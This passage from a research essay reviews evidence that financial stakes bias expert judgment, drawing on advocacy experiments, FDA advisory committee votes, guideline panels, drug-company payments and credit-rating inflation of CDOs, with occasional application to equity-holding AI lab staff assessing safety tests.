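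The experimenters paid the advisers in three ways. Some got a flat $9, some got $3 plus a payment that rose with their client's success, and some got $3 plus whatever the client chose to give them afterward, up to $10. Advisers on the flat fee gained nothing from taking their client's side, but their private valuations favored their client too. The method of payment had no significant effect on the size of this bias. In the last experiment, where every adviser got the flat fee, the two sides' valuations were still $5.2 million apart.

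In this experiment, advisers' beliefs changed because they had a side, but the method of payment did affect their advice. Only 17% of advisers hoping for a reward from the client endorsed the client's valuation as it stood, compared with about half of the others. Two thirds of the changes they suggested pushed the price further in the client's favour.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. There were only 56 advisers spread over six combinations of side and pay, or about nine in each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money on belief. The advisers had also seen their client's valuation before giving their own, and the number may have stuck in their minds. (Statistically adjusting for the client's figure did not remove the difference between the sides.)

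A $3 bonus also gives people little reason to be careful. Engel and Glockner (2012), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, offered substantially more to people who played a prosecutor or defence counsel and then predicted the court's ruling. Their predictions still favoured the side they had played, mainly because they gave less weight to the evidence against it.

The best test of larger bonuses outside the laboratory comes from international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each team a side shortly before the debate. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, asked experienced debaters factual questions related to the motion and paid them for accurate answers. The debaters' answers, and their confidence in their side, shifted toward the position they had to argue. The shift remained when the accuracy payment was ten times larger, and after the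 debaters had spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, and the debaters were motivated by winning rather than by money. But the shift occurred even though debaters have much more practice than most people at arguing both sides of a question.

Paying people for accuracy can therefore reveal that they are lying, but it does little to correct a sincere mistake. A debater who prepared by collecting arguments for one side has no more accurate belief to report, however much she earns for the right answer. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of their group's experiments, likewise attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. This may be why writing down the weaknesses of one's own case helped when a bonus did not.

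### What owning something does

Research on ownership itself is closer to the case of equity, because a shareholder need not have an opponent to beat or a client to please, but its findings are less clear-cut. *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas, 2021) reports experiments in which people received good or bad news about the quality of goods they did or did not own. Owners became more optimistic than non-owners after good news and more pessimistic after bad news. Non-owners changed their beliefs by roughly as much as the evidence justified, so the owners were overreacting.

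If lab employees behaved like the owners in these experiments, an alarming test result would frighten them more than it would an outsider, and they would be too optimistic mainly after a run of good news, such as several successful launches and a rising share price. Simple wishful thinking would instead lead owners to dismiss bad news.

The two lines of evidence may differ because people were given different kinds of information. The ownership experiments gave them a clear signal, while the motorcycle file was 27 pages of conflicting testimony, from which each side could pick what suited it. Safety test results range from clear to conflicting. Participants in the ownership experiments also had no part in making the goods, and the goods would not have changed their lives. An engineer with $10 million in stock has more to protect, including her opinion of her own work.

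Experiments that give people real shares have mostly measured political views and votes. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Jha and Shayo studied more than 1,300 likely voters before Israel's 2015 election. They randomly gave some of them Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and paid them to trade for up to seven weeks, while a control group received no assets. The traders moved toward parties that supported the peace process and became less opposed to making concessions for peace. One vote would not move the price of their assets, so they had no direct financial reason to vote that way.

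This is good evidence that a modest, temporary stake can change political opinions, though the change may not have been a bias. The traders became more aware of the economic risks of conflict, which they may have learned by following the markets. The result also depends on people reporting their votes honestly, since the ballot was secret. And the stake made its owners more concerned about a danger. War threatens nearly every asset in a region, so people who own those assets have reason to want peace. A shareholder in one AI lab, however, could lose money from a safety rule that benefits everyone else.

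A field experiment in England tested opinions about markets more directly by giving participants substantial sums to invest over six weeks. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How equity ownership shapes values* (2020), those who invested in stocks moved to the right on questions such as merit and personal responsibility. These questions concern values and have no correct answer that researchers could pay for, so the study separates what people believe from what they say less cleanly than the motorcycle case does. Still, someone whose view of markets has shifted may see less need to regulate AI companies even if their estimate of the danger stays the same.

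### What disclosure does to the adviser

*The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, finds that virtually every policy meant to reduce the harm from conflicts of interest includes disclosure. If a stake changes what advisers believe, the people who hear the disclosure must work out how much to discount the advice, and they are not good at it.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students estimated the value of the coins in a jar they could see only briefly, with advice from other students who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their conflict was kept secret and about $24 when the estimators knew of it. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to offset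 the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off.

In a later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested two explanations for why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or because they feel entitled to once they have warned them. Showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side was a partial remedy. For an AI lab, that would mean publishing an independent evaluator's interpretation of a test result next to its own.

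The students in the coin-jar experiment never meet again, but real advisers often have a reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation to a similar experiment and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review studies with conflicting results. In some experiments, feedback, penalties and professional norms offset the harm. Cain and Banker distrust many of the favourable results because disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose.

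The 2005 experiment has a similar limitation, since its advisers knew that they were exaggerating. An engineer who sincerely believes that the risk is 3% isn't misstating her view, so disclosing her shares might not change what she says. Her listeners would still have to decide how to adjust her estimate. People can count the coins in a jar afterward and learn how much to discount the next suggestion, but they have no similar way to find out whether the 3% from a forecaster who owns $10 million of lab stock should be 4% or 10%.

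## Do financial ties change medical experts' votes and findings?

The advisers in the coin-jar experiment were students with a few dollars at stake, whereas doctors who advise the FDA vote on whether drugs should reach patients. The agency publishes meeting transcripts that include statements about who has a financial tie, so researchers can compare thousands of votes by experts with and without one. But nobody assigned the ties at random, so a difference in votes could be a selection effect.

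### Drug advisory committees

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. When the FDA wants advice on a drug, a committee hears from the company seeking approval, FDA staff and members of the public, then often votes on a question such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA follows its advisers in most cases, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, and when it departs from their advice, it does so more often to approve a drug than to reject one.

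Each committee includes outside doctors and academics and, by law, a consumer representative. The FDA has also appointed patient representatives since 1991. Before each meeting, members list their investments, jobs, patents, grants, and consulting and speaking work on a disclosure form. An official reads a statement of the relevant ties aloud when the meeting opens. Guidance from 2002 added that, for meetings about a specific product, the statement should include each tie's dollar range and whether the tie is with the sponsor or a competitor.

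Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed the transcripts of all 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voter declared a conflict, most often consulting work or an investment. The FDA rarely excluded anyone, and members recused themselves on only 1% of the occasions when they could have attended.

The researchers then tested whether the conflicted voters had decided any outcome. For each suitable meeting about a specific product, they took one yes-or-no question, removed the votes of everyone with a conflict and recounted. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, and it stayed the same at 4. The outcome did not change at any of the meetings.

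Some of the 31 to 8 split is due to arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If a committee backs a drug by 12 votes to 0 and three of its members have ties, excluding them makes the vote 9 to 0. The margin shrinks by three even though those three voted the same way as their colleagues. Up to half of the votes in the recount were unanimous in the drug's favour.

A better test compares people who voted on the same drug at the same meeting. Lurie and colleagues found that voters with any conflict were 1.10 times as likely to back the drug as voters without one. For those with a tie to a competitor, the figure was 1.20. For those with a tie to the sponsor, it was 0.74, which would mean they were less likely to back the drug. But that estimate came from only 11 meetings, and its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 0.39 to 1.39,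 which includes 1, or no difference.

The result for competitors is odd, because someone who owns shares in a rival company usually loses when the drug succeeds. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may reflect a friendly attitude toward the industry in general, and that the FDA may have screened out people with large ties to the sponsor while letting in people with large ties to its rivals. Both explanations could hold without any expert having voted in exchange for money.

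Ties might still have decided the advice of a 2005 committee that considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members. Without those members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting fell outside the years of the study and became famous because of its result, so it is a poor guide to the typical meeting. But it shows that conflicted voters can be numerous enough to affect the outcome when opinion is divided.

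### One company or several?

The 2006 study covered too few meetings to show much about ties to the sponsor. An unpublished study for the FDA in 2009 also found no significant link between members' ties and their votes. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with ties only to the sponsor from members who also had ties to its competitors.

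Her results are odds ratios. The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so if members with no ties vote yes 60% of the time, their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.49 raises those odds to about 2.24, or a yes vote 69% of the time. The table applies the same invented 60% starting point to each of her estimates. The ranges are approximate and derived from her p-values.

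| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio compared with no ties | Approximate 95% range | Yes votes, if members with no ties vote yes 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 1.0 to 2.1 | 69% |
| On an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 1.6 to 15 | 88% |

Pham-Kanter found a clear effect only for committee members with exclusive ties to the sponsor. If industry money in general made experts generous, members paid by both the sponsor and its rivals should have favoured the sponsor about as much. The result fits an explanation based on loyalty to a particular company. A doctor who consults for five firms has no single side to take, while a doctor who works with one firm is more like a student who has learned that she represents the motorcyclist. Members of a company's advisory board have more than a fee to influence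 them, because they meet its staff, hear its plans and see it act on their suggestions.

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016) reports that members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no ties. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike" and that a simple tally of them would "lose some good along with the bad".

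The evidence for loyalty is weaker than the contrast between "significant" and "not significant" suggests, because the ranges for exclusive and multiple ties overlap heavily and a gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily arise by chance. The advisory-board effect is large but very imprecise. It could also arise because companies are likely to invite specialists who already think well of their drugs.

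*Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* describes a survey of 124 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier trials) of blood-pressure drugs. Meta-analyses whose authors had ties to only one drug company were significantly more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

### What later committee research found

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, are the main sceptics. They found a consistent but weak link between financial ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. Characteristics such as a member's level of expertise explained votes better than financial ties did.

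Cooper and Golec examined what happened after an act of Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts of interest. The average expertise of members dropped sharply, and votes for approval rose. So even if financial ties bias some experts, a ban can replace them with people who know less and are no tougher on companies.

Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015) describes an earlier version of the research, which reported that recommendations from committees with conflicted members agreed more often with the FDA's final decisions and with the stock market's predictions. Agreement with the FDA is an imperfect test of good judgment, because the agency sees the committee's vote before it decides. The market's prediction is more independent, but traders bet on whether the FDA will approve a drug and may care little about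 harms that emerge years later.

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of meetings from 1997 to 2022. It found mixed evidence on whether members' financial ties were linked to their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties were more likely to support the drug, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1.

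Public speakers, unlike members, come to persuade. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 times a sponsor had paid for a speaker's flight, and a company has no reason to pay for a critic's travel. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, reported similar results from its researchers' study of 1,481 testimonies between 2015 and 2023. Most speakers favoured approval, especially those with conflicts and those who had used the drug or had a relative who had. A patient whose travel the company pays for may also sincerely support the drug because they feel better on it.

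FDA panel members who represent patients or consumers can have ties that the agency's disclosure form largely misses. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, traced the outside activities of these representatives at 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies that year, and at about 11% the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review. About 2% of the disclosure form covers such relationships, and that part does not ask for a list. The FDA can waive an apparent conflict of this kind. It issues these waivers at 27% of meetings but has never published them.

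The researchers did not test whether these representatives voted differently. Each committee has only one or two of them. But at least 60% of votes are not unanimous, so a couple of votes can sometimes matter.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the FDA's own decisions about conflicts. In March 2026, GAO reported that the agency had no final guidance on how it decides whether a financial conflict exists and did not tell the public how it makes these decisions. New votes are becoming rarer too. Advisory committees met only seven times in 2025, down from an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024, according to the National Center for Health Research's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

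### Guideline panels

Financial ties are common among the people who write clinical guidelines, which recommend treatments that doctors may follow for years. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* covers 45 Danish guidelines, of which 43 had at least one author with a conflict. Of 254 authors, 135 had conflicts, but only one guideline included a conflict statement, and it covered three people.

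Rules have not always kept panels independent. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Biomedical Industry* looks at 41 organisations that required most members of a guideline panel to be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had published a guideline for which most panel members disclosed ties to companies.

Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) pooled earlier studies to find out whether such ties affect recommendations. Their paper, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, covers guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews (surveys of research without a systematic search). In the table, a relative risk above 1 means that documents by people with financial conflicts favoured the drug or device more often than documents by people without them. The last column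 shows how many documents of the first kind a doctor would have to read, instead of the second, to find one extra favourable recommendation.

| Type of document | Documents pooled | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Number needed to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 | 9.1 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 | 7.7 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 | 2.3 |
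| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 | 8.3 |
| All four types | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 | 7.1 |

The first four estimates are above 1, but each of their intervals includes 1, so each is consistent with ties making no difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of 86 guidelines have authors with conflicts, and that 30 of those 40 recommend the drug, compared with 27 of the other 46. The rates are 75% and 59%, so the relative risk is about 1.28. If three of the 30 favourable panels had decided the other way, it would be 1.15. A few panels might differ for reasons unrelated to money, such as who attended the meeting. The 95% interval around 1.28 runs from about 0.95 to 1.73, which includes a modest bias against the drug, no bias, and a large bias in its favour.

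Such a result is therefore weak evidence for bias, but it is not evidence that ties are harmless. The four estimates are more informative together. If ties had no effect and each estimate were equally likely to land above or below 1, all four would land above 1 only one time in 16. When Nejstgaard and colleagues combined the four types of document, the interval ran from 1.09 to 1.44 and no longer included 1. They had not planned that analysis in advance, which makes it slightly weaker evidence.

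In 15 of the 21 studies in the review, the documents with and without conflicts could have differed in other ways, such as in the drugs they covered. If companies hire most of their consultants to work on their most promising products, experts with ties will write more often about drugs that deserve praise. Including more documents would make the estimate more precise but would not correct for such differences. Nejstgaard and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low, depending on the type of document and the rating method.

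The review's most precise figure comes from 17,816 individual committee votes, in which members with financial conflicts were 1.14 times as likely to vote for approval as members without them (interval 1.07 to 1.21). At that ratio, if 60% of members without conflicts backed a drug, about 68% of those with conflicts would. This difference is close to what Pham-Kanter's odds ratio for exclusive ties implies, and much smaller than the shift that readers of newspaper stories about corruption might expect among auditors or lawyers.

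Opinion pieces had the largest estimate, and Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest this may be because their authors have the most room for interpretation. Guideline panels often have to follow a standard method, and narrative reviews go through peer review. The forensic experts in the last section also differed most on the more subjective of their two instruments.

The review also includes one study of professional interests, covering 12 breast cancer screening guidelines. Panels that included a radiologist were 2.10 times as likely to recommend routine screening, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 4.77. Radiologists earn money from screening and spend their careers finding tumours, so the study can't separate the effects of income and professional conviction.

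### Who pays for the study

Committees and guideline panels can only weigh the evidence they have, and drug companies pay for much of it. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies with others. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

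Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, with both confidence intervals well above 1. The interval for harms ran from 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to show that sponsored studies report fewer harms. Some summaries claim that they do, including one by TranspariMED (2017), a campaign for research transparency.

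Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored trials did about as well as others on how they assigned patients to treatments, whether doctors could foresee the assignments, how many patients dropped out, and whether the reports left out outcomes. Sponsored trials did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. However, their conclusions agreed with their results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies. The reviewers concluded that the industry's bias lies in something the standard checks don't measure.

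One possible explanation is the choice of comparator, the treatment a new drug is tested against. A company can test its drug against a placebo when a good treatment exists, or against a rival drug at a dose too low to work or high enough to cause side effects. Such a trial can pass the usual checks, with patients randomly assigned and results accurately recorded, even though the comparison favours the sponsor.

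In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with each other. In 90% of the company-sponsored trials, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. Different sponsors' trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions, which is hard to explain if companies were only funding trials of drugs they expected to win. The researchers pointed to doses, patient selection, statistical methods and the wording of reports as possible causes.

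Selective publication adds to the effect, and it can mislead readers without anyone writing anything false. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the journal literature on 12 antidepressants with the FDA's files on 74 registered trials. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were presented as not positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, while the FDA considered 51% of all the registered trials positive.

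Mixed funding might dilute a sponsor's influence, and some recent evidence fits this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent trials with industry money. Among trials funded only by companies, 92% favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders. But public funders may choose to join riskier or more uncertain projects, so the gap doesn't show that their involvement reduced bias.

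Scientists can also disagree about evidence that is already public. In 1995, researchers reported that some calcium-channel blockers, a common type of blood-pressure drug, might raise the risk of a heart attack, and a long dispute followed. *Conflict of Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (Stelfox et al., 1998) examined 70 articles and letters about the drugs and surveyed their authors about their finances. Among authors who supported the drugs, 96% had a financial relationship with a company that made them, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics.

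A company tie made it much easier to predict an author's position, but the direction of cause is unclear. All of the supporters had a tie to at least one drug company, whether or not it made calcium-channel blockers, compared with 43% of critics. This could mean that industry money makes doctors more favourable to drugs in general, or that companies seek out doctors who already are. The survey took place after the authors had published their opinions, so it can't show whether the ties or the opinions came first.

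### Does the effect grow with the amount?

Since 2013, US law has required drug companies to report payments to doctors, including meals. In *Pharmaceutical Industry-Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (2016), Colette DeJong and colleagues matched these records with prescriptions for older Americans. They studied four heavily promoted brand-name drugs that each competed with cheaper alternatives. About 95% of the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average.

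Doctors who had received a single meal connected with a drug prescribed it more often than doctors who had received none. The odds ratios ranged from 1.18 for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin to 2.18 for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. The odds ratio was 1.70 for the blood-pressure drug nebivolol, which made up 3.3% of prescriptions for its class overall. That ratio would raise a 3.3% share to about 5.5%. Doctors who received more meals, or meals that cost more than $20, prescribed the drugs at even higher rates.

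Aaron Mitchell and colleagues found the same pattern more widely in a 2021 review of 36 studies of drug company payments and prescribing. In 30 of the studies, every analysis linked payments with more prescribing of the company's drug or with more expensive prescribing, and no study found only null results. All 25 studies that compared payments by size or frequency found larger differences in prescribing with larger or more frequent payments.

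These results suggest that even very small payments affect prescribing and that larger ones affect it more. A free sandwich is worth little to a doctor who earns several hundred thousand dollars a year, so financial gain can't explain much of the effect. Loyalty, gratitude and the sales pitch that comes with the sandwich are better explanations. Larger payments may also go with more prescribing partly because sales staff spend most on doctors who already write many prescriptions.

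Committee members can also receive money after they vote. Charles Piller reported in *Science* in 2018 that 40 of 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs later received more than $10,000 from the makers of those drugs or their competitors. Seven received more than $1 million. Most of these payments may simply reflect that companies want to work with leading specialists, whom the FDA also picks for its committees. But a member who has watched colleagues receive such payments may expect one too. The FDA's disclosure form covers interests under negotiation, but not payments that a member only expects.

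There is little evidence on equity specifically. In Pham-Kanter's Milbank Quarterly study, ownership interests made up a quarter of the conflicts, and members with a stake in the sponsor alone were more likely to vote in its favour. But she emphasises advisory boards in her conclusions, and these bring fees and contact with the company without necessarily including shares. Equity is rarer among guideline authors. Only 10 of the 135 Danish authors with conflicts held any, so even a thorough study of guidelines would have few shareholders to compare.

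The committee data also leave out the largest stakes. At the time of the 2006 study, the FDA automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company. Of the investments that members and voting consultants disclosed with a dollar value, 30% were above $25,000. The records therefore cover people with modest stakes they could afford to lose, and we can't tell from them how an expert votes when most of her wealth depends on the answer.

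Nejstgaard and colleagues found no difference between types of financial tie, or between documents in which most authors had ties and those in which a minority did. They considered these comparisons crude and based on little data. They measured how many authors had ties, not how much each received, so their result doesn't conflict with the evidence from prescribing.

### Do companies hire doctors who already agree?

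Companies may simply pay doctors who already like their drugs, which could distort every comparison between paid and unpaid doctors. This includes the evidence on meals, since sales representatives don't choose their lunch guests at random.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing how often each doctor prescribes a drug before and after a payment from its maker, since a constant preference for the drug can't produce a change. Colleen Carey, Ethan Lieber and Sarah Miller did this in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (2021). Prescribing rose in the months just after the payment. Before it, prescribing had followed the same trend among doctors who would later be paid and doctors who would not.

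Contact with the company therefore seems to have changed what doctors did, but the money may not have been the cause. A payment usually comes with a conversation about the drug, and the doctor may have learned something useful. Carey and colleagues also studied five major drugs as cheaper generic versions arrived. Doctors who had taken money from the brand's maker moved their patients to the generic as quickly as other doctors. If gratitude had been the main influence, they should have been slower.

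A company might also choose to approach a doctor just as she becomes interested in a drug. Studying changes in hospital rules avoids this problem, because neither the doctor nor the company chooses when they happen. Ian Larkin and colleagues (2017) studied 19 American teaching hospitals that had restricted visits and gifts from sales representatives, and compared their doctors with similar doctors elsewhere. After the restrictions, the average promoted drug's share of prescriptions fell by 1.67 percentage points from about 19%, a relative drop of almost 9%. The drop was modest, and not every hospital saw a clear change. Because the rules restricted visits as well as gifts, the study measures the effect of company contact as a whole.

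Of the 36 studies in Mitchell's review, nine checked whether the change in prescribing followed the payment, and all nine found that it did. The evidence that contact with companies affects prescribing is fairly strong, because several methods that handle selection in different ways agree. Studies of committee votes and guidelines can't make such comparisons. Most experts vote on a given drug only once, so researchers can't compare the same person's votes on it before and after contact with the company.

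## Did pay and ownership distort ratings and risk-taking in finance?

Unlike a drug committee, a bond-rating agency rates thousands of bonds, and a rival agency often rates the same ones. In 1974 Standard & Poor's (S&P) changed who paid for its ratings, so researchers could compare its ratings before and after.

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P's scale runs from AAA down through AA, A and BBB to D, for a borrower in default. Rating agencies sold their ratings to investors until the 1970s, when they switched to the issuer-pays model, in which the seller of a bond pays the agency that rates it. A better rating lets the seller borrow at a lower interest rate, so sellers have reason to prefer a generous agency. The agency also has a reputation to protect, because nobody will pay for a rating that investors ignore.

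### When the sellers began to pay

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's had charged issuers since 1970. S&P charged investors until July 1974, and its ratings before then were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. Safer borrowers would not explain this change, because they would have raised both agencies' ratings.

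S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase lowered interest rates by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the average issuer $51,000 a year, which implies a bond of about $51 million. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

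This is good evidence that payment changed the ratings, but it doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh while investors were paying. Investors can also want generous ratings. Some must hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so they gain if a high-interest bond also has a high grade. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade such bonds.

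The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that issuer-pays is less biased than the alternatives. It points out that even among mortgage securities, those with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years. But an agency can rank bonds correctly and still rate all of them too high.

Some scholars who study ratings have conflicts of interest themselves. Badoer, Demiroglu and James disclose in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that S&P retained James as a paid expert in lawsuits over its ratings. They say this did not affect their analysis, which may be true, but readers can't check it.

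### How a pool of loans became AAA

Before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, the agencies' fastest-growing business was rating collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO buys a pool of loans or bonds, often mortgage securities, and pays for it by selling its own debt in layers called tranches. If borrowers in the pool default, the lowest tranche absorbs the first losses and the AAA tranche absorbs the last.

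An agency's analysts estimate how likely each asset in the pool is to default and how much money investors would recover if it did. They also estimate the correlation, which is how strongly the assets tend to default together. Suppose a pool contains ten mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that five or more default is about 1 in 600. If all ten homeowners work at the same factory and would default together, the chance is 1 in 10.

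From these estimates a computer simulation produces a range of possible losses. The analysts then look for the loss *L* that satisfies

P(loss > *L*) = *D*,

where *D* is the historical default rate of AAA company bonds. If *L* is 32.5% of the pool, then, ignoring interest and other complications, the top 67.5% of the debt is as safe as an AAA bond and can have that rating. A lower estimate of the correlation makes *L* smaller and the AAA tranche larger, and a larger AAA tranche makes the deal more profitable for the bank that arranges it.

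According to Griffin and Tang's 2009 draft of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, banks could influence a CDO's rating in several ways. They had free access to the agencies' software, so they could adjust a deal until it passed before asking for a rating. They also discussed the assumptions with the analysts. If the two sides could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee and go to another agency.

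Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three major rating agencies. They built a simple simulation that gave results close to those of the agency's model, but the agency's ratings often differed from its model's results. In 84% of the deals, the AAA tranche was larger than the model allowed, and the average addition was 12.1% of the deal.

| CDOs, grouped by how much the model allowed | AAA share allowed by the model | Amount added | AAA share actually given |
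|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | 26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | About 85% | About 0 | 85.3% |

The deals that were riskiest under the model therefore received the largest additions to their AAA tranches. An experienced manager or an insurance policy might justify a larger AAA tranche, but neither explained the pattern. Griffin and Tang (2012) report that deals with larger additions later suffered more severe downgrades, so the analysts' judgment made the ratings worse.

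The 2009 draft also found that the agency had relaxed its definition of AAA. Until March 2007, only 1.4% of the CDOs met its published AAA default standard, and more than 90% met only the AA standard. Griffin and Tang estimate that without the two departures, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average.

It is harder to tell whether the analysts knew. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the most famous, an analyst complained that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". She plainly knew, but most of her colleagues left no such record, and some may have thought the model was too harsh on unusual deals.

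### Two departments, one model

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares the numbers that two departments of one agency put into the same model. The ratings department assessed each new CDO, and its staff had to win business and work with the banks. The surveillance department monitored the deal afterward.

In 355 deals that surveillance assessed within 180 days of the first rating, its measure of correlation was on average 14.9% higher than the ratings department's. Surveillance judged the pool's assets to be at least one notch worse than the ratings department had in 36.8% of the deals, and at least one notch better in only 9.9%. The deals on which the departments disagreed most were more likely to be downgraded, which suggests that surveillance was right.

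Griffin and Tang tested several innocent explanations for the gap between the two reports, including changes to the pool after the first rating and a worsening housing market. The gap was just as clear in deals with nearly complete pools and in deals from before 2007. By the surveillance team's figures, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test, but the agency seems not to have acted on these figures.

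Both departments worked for the same owners, so a general interest in the company's success can't explain the gap between them. Contact with clients and pressure to close deals are more plausible explanations. An AI lab could make the same comparison by asking staff who aren't involved in a launch to score the same test results as the launch team.

Competition among rating agencies also mattered. Banks might have been "shopping", asking several agencies and choosing the most favorable rating, or agencies might have been "catering", loosening their standards to match a rival's. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If shopping were the only explanation, tranches with two ratings should have defaulted less often, since a second AAA rating should be a sign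 of quality. They also found that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

Rating agencies seem to have given the most generous ratings to the banks that brought them the most business. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan, 2012) compared mortgage-backed securities from large and small issuers. During the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher interest on large issuers' securities than on similar ones from small issuers, and the large issuers' securities later lost more of their value. Investors therefore suspected some ratings inflation and charged for it, though the later losses suggest they didn't charge enough.

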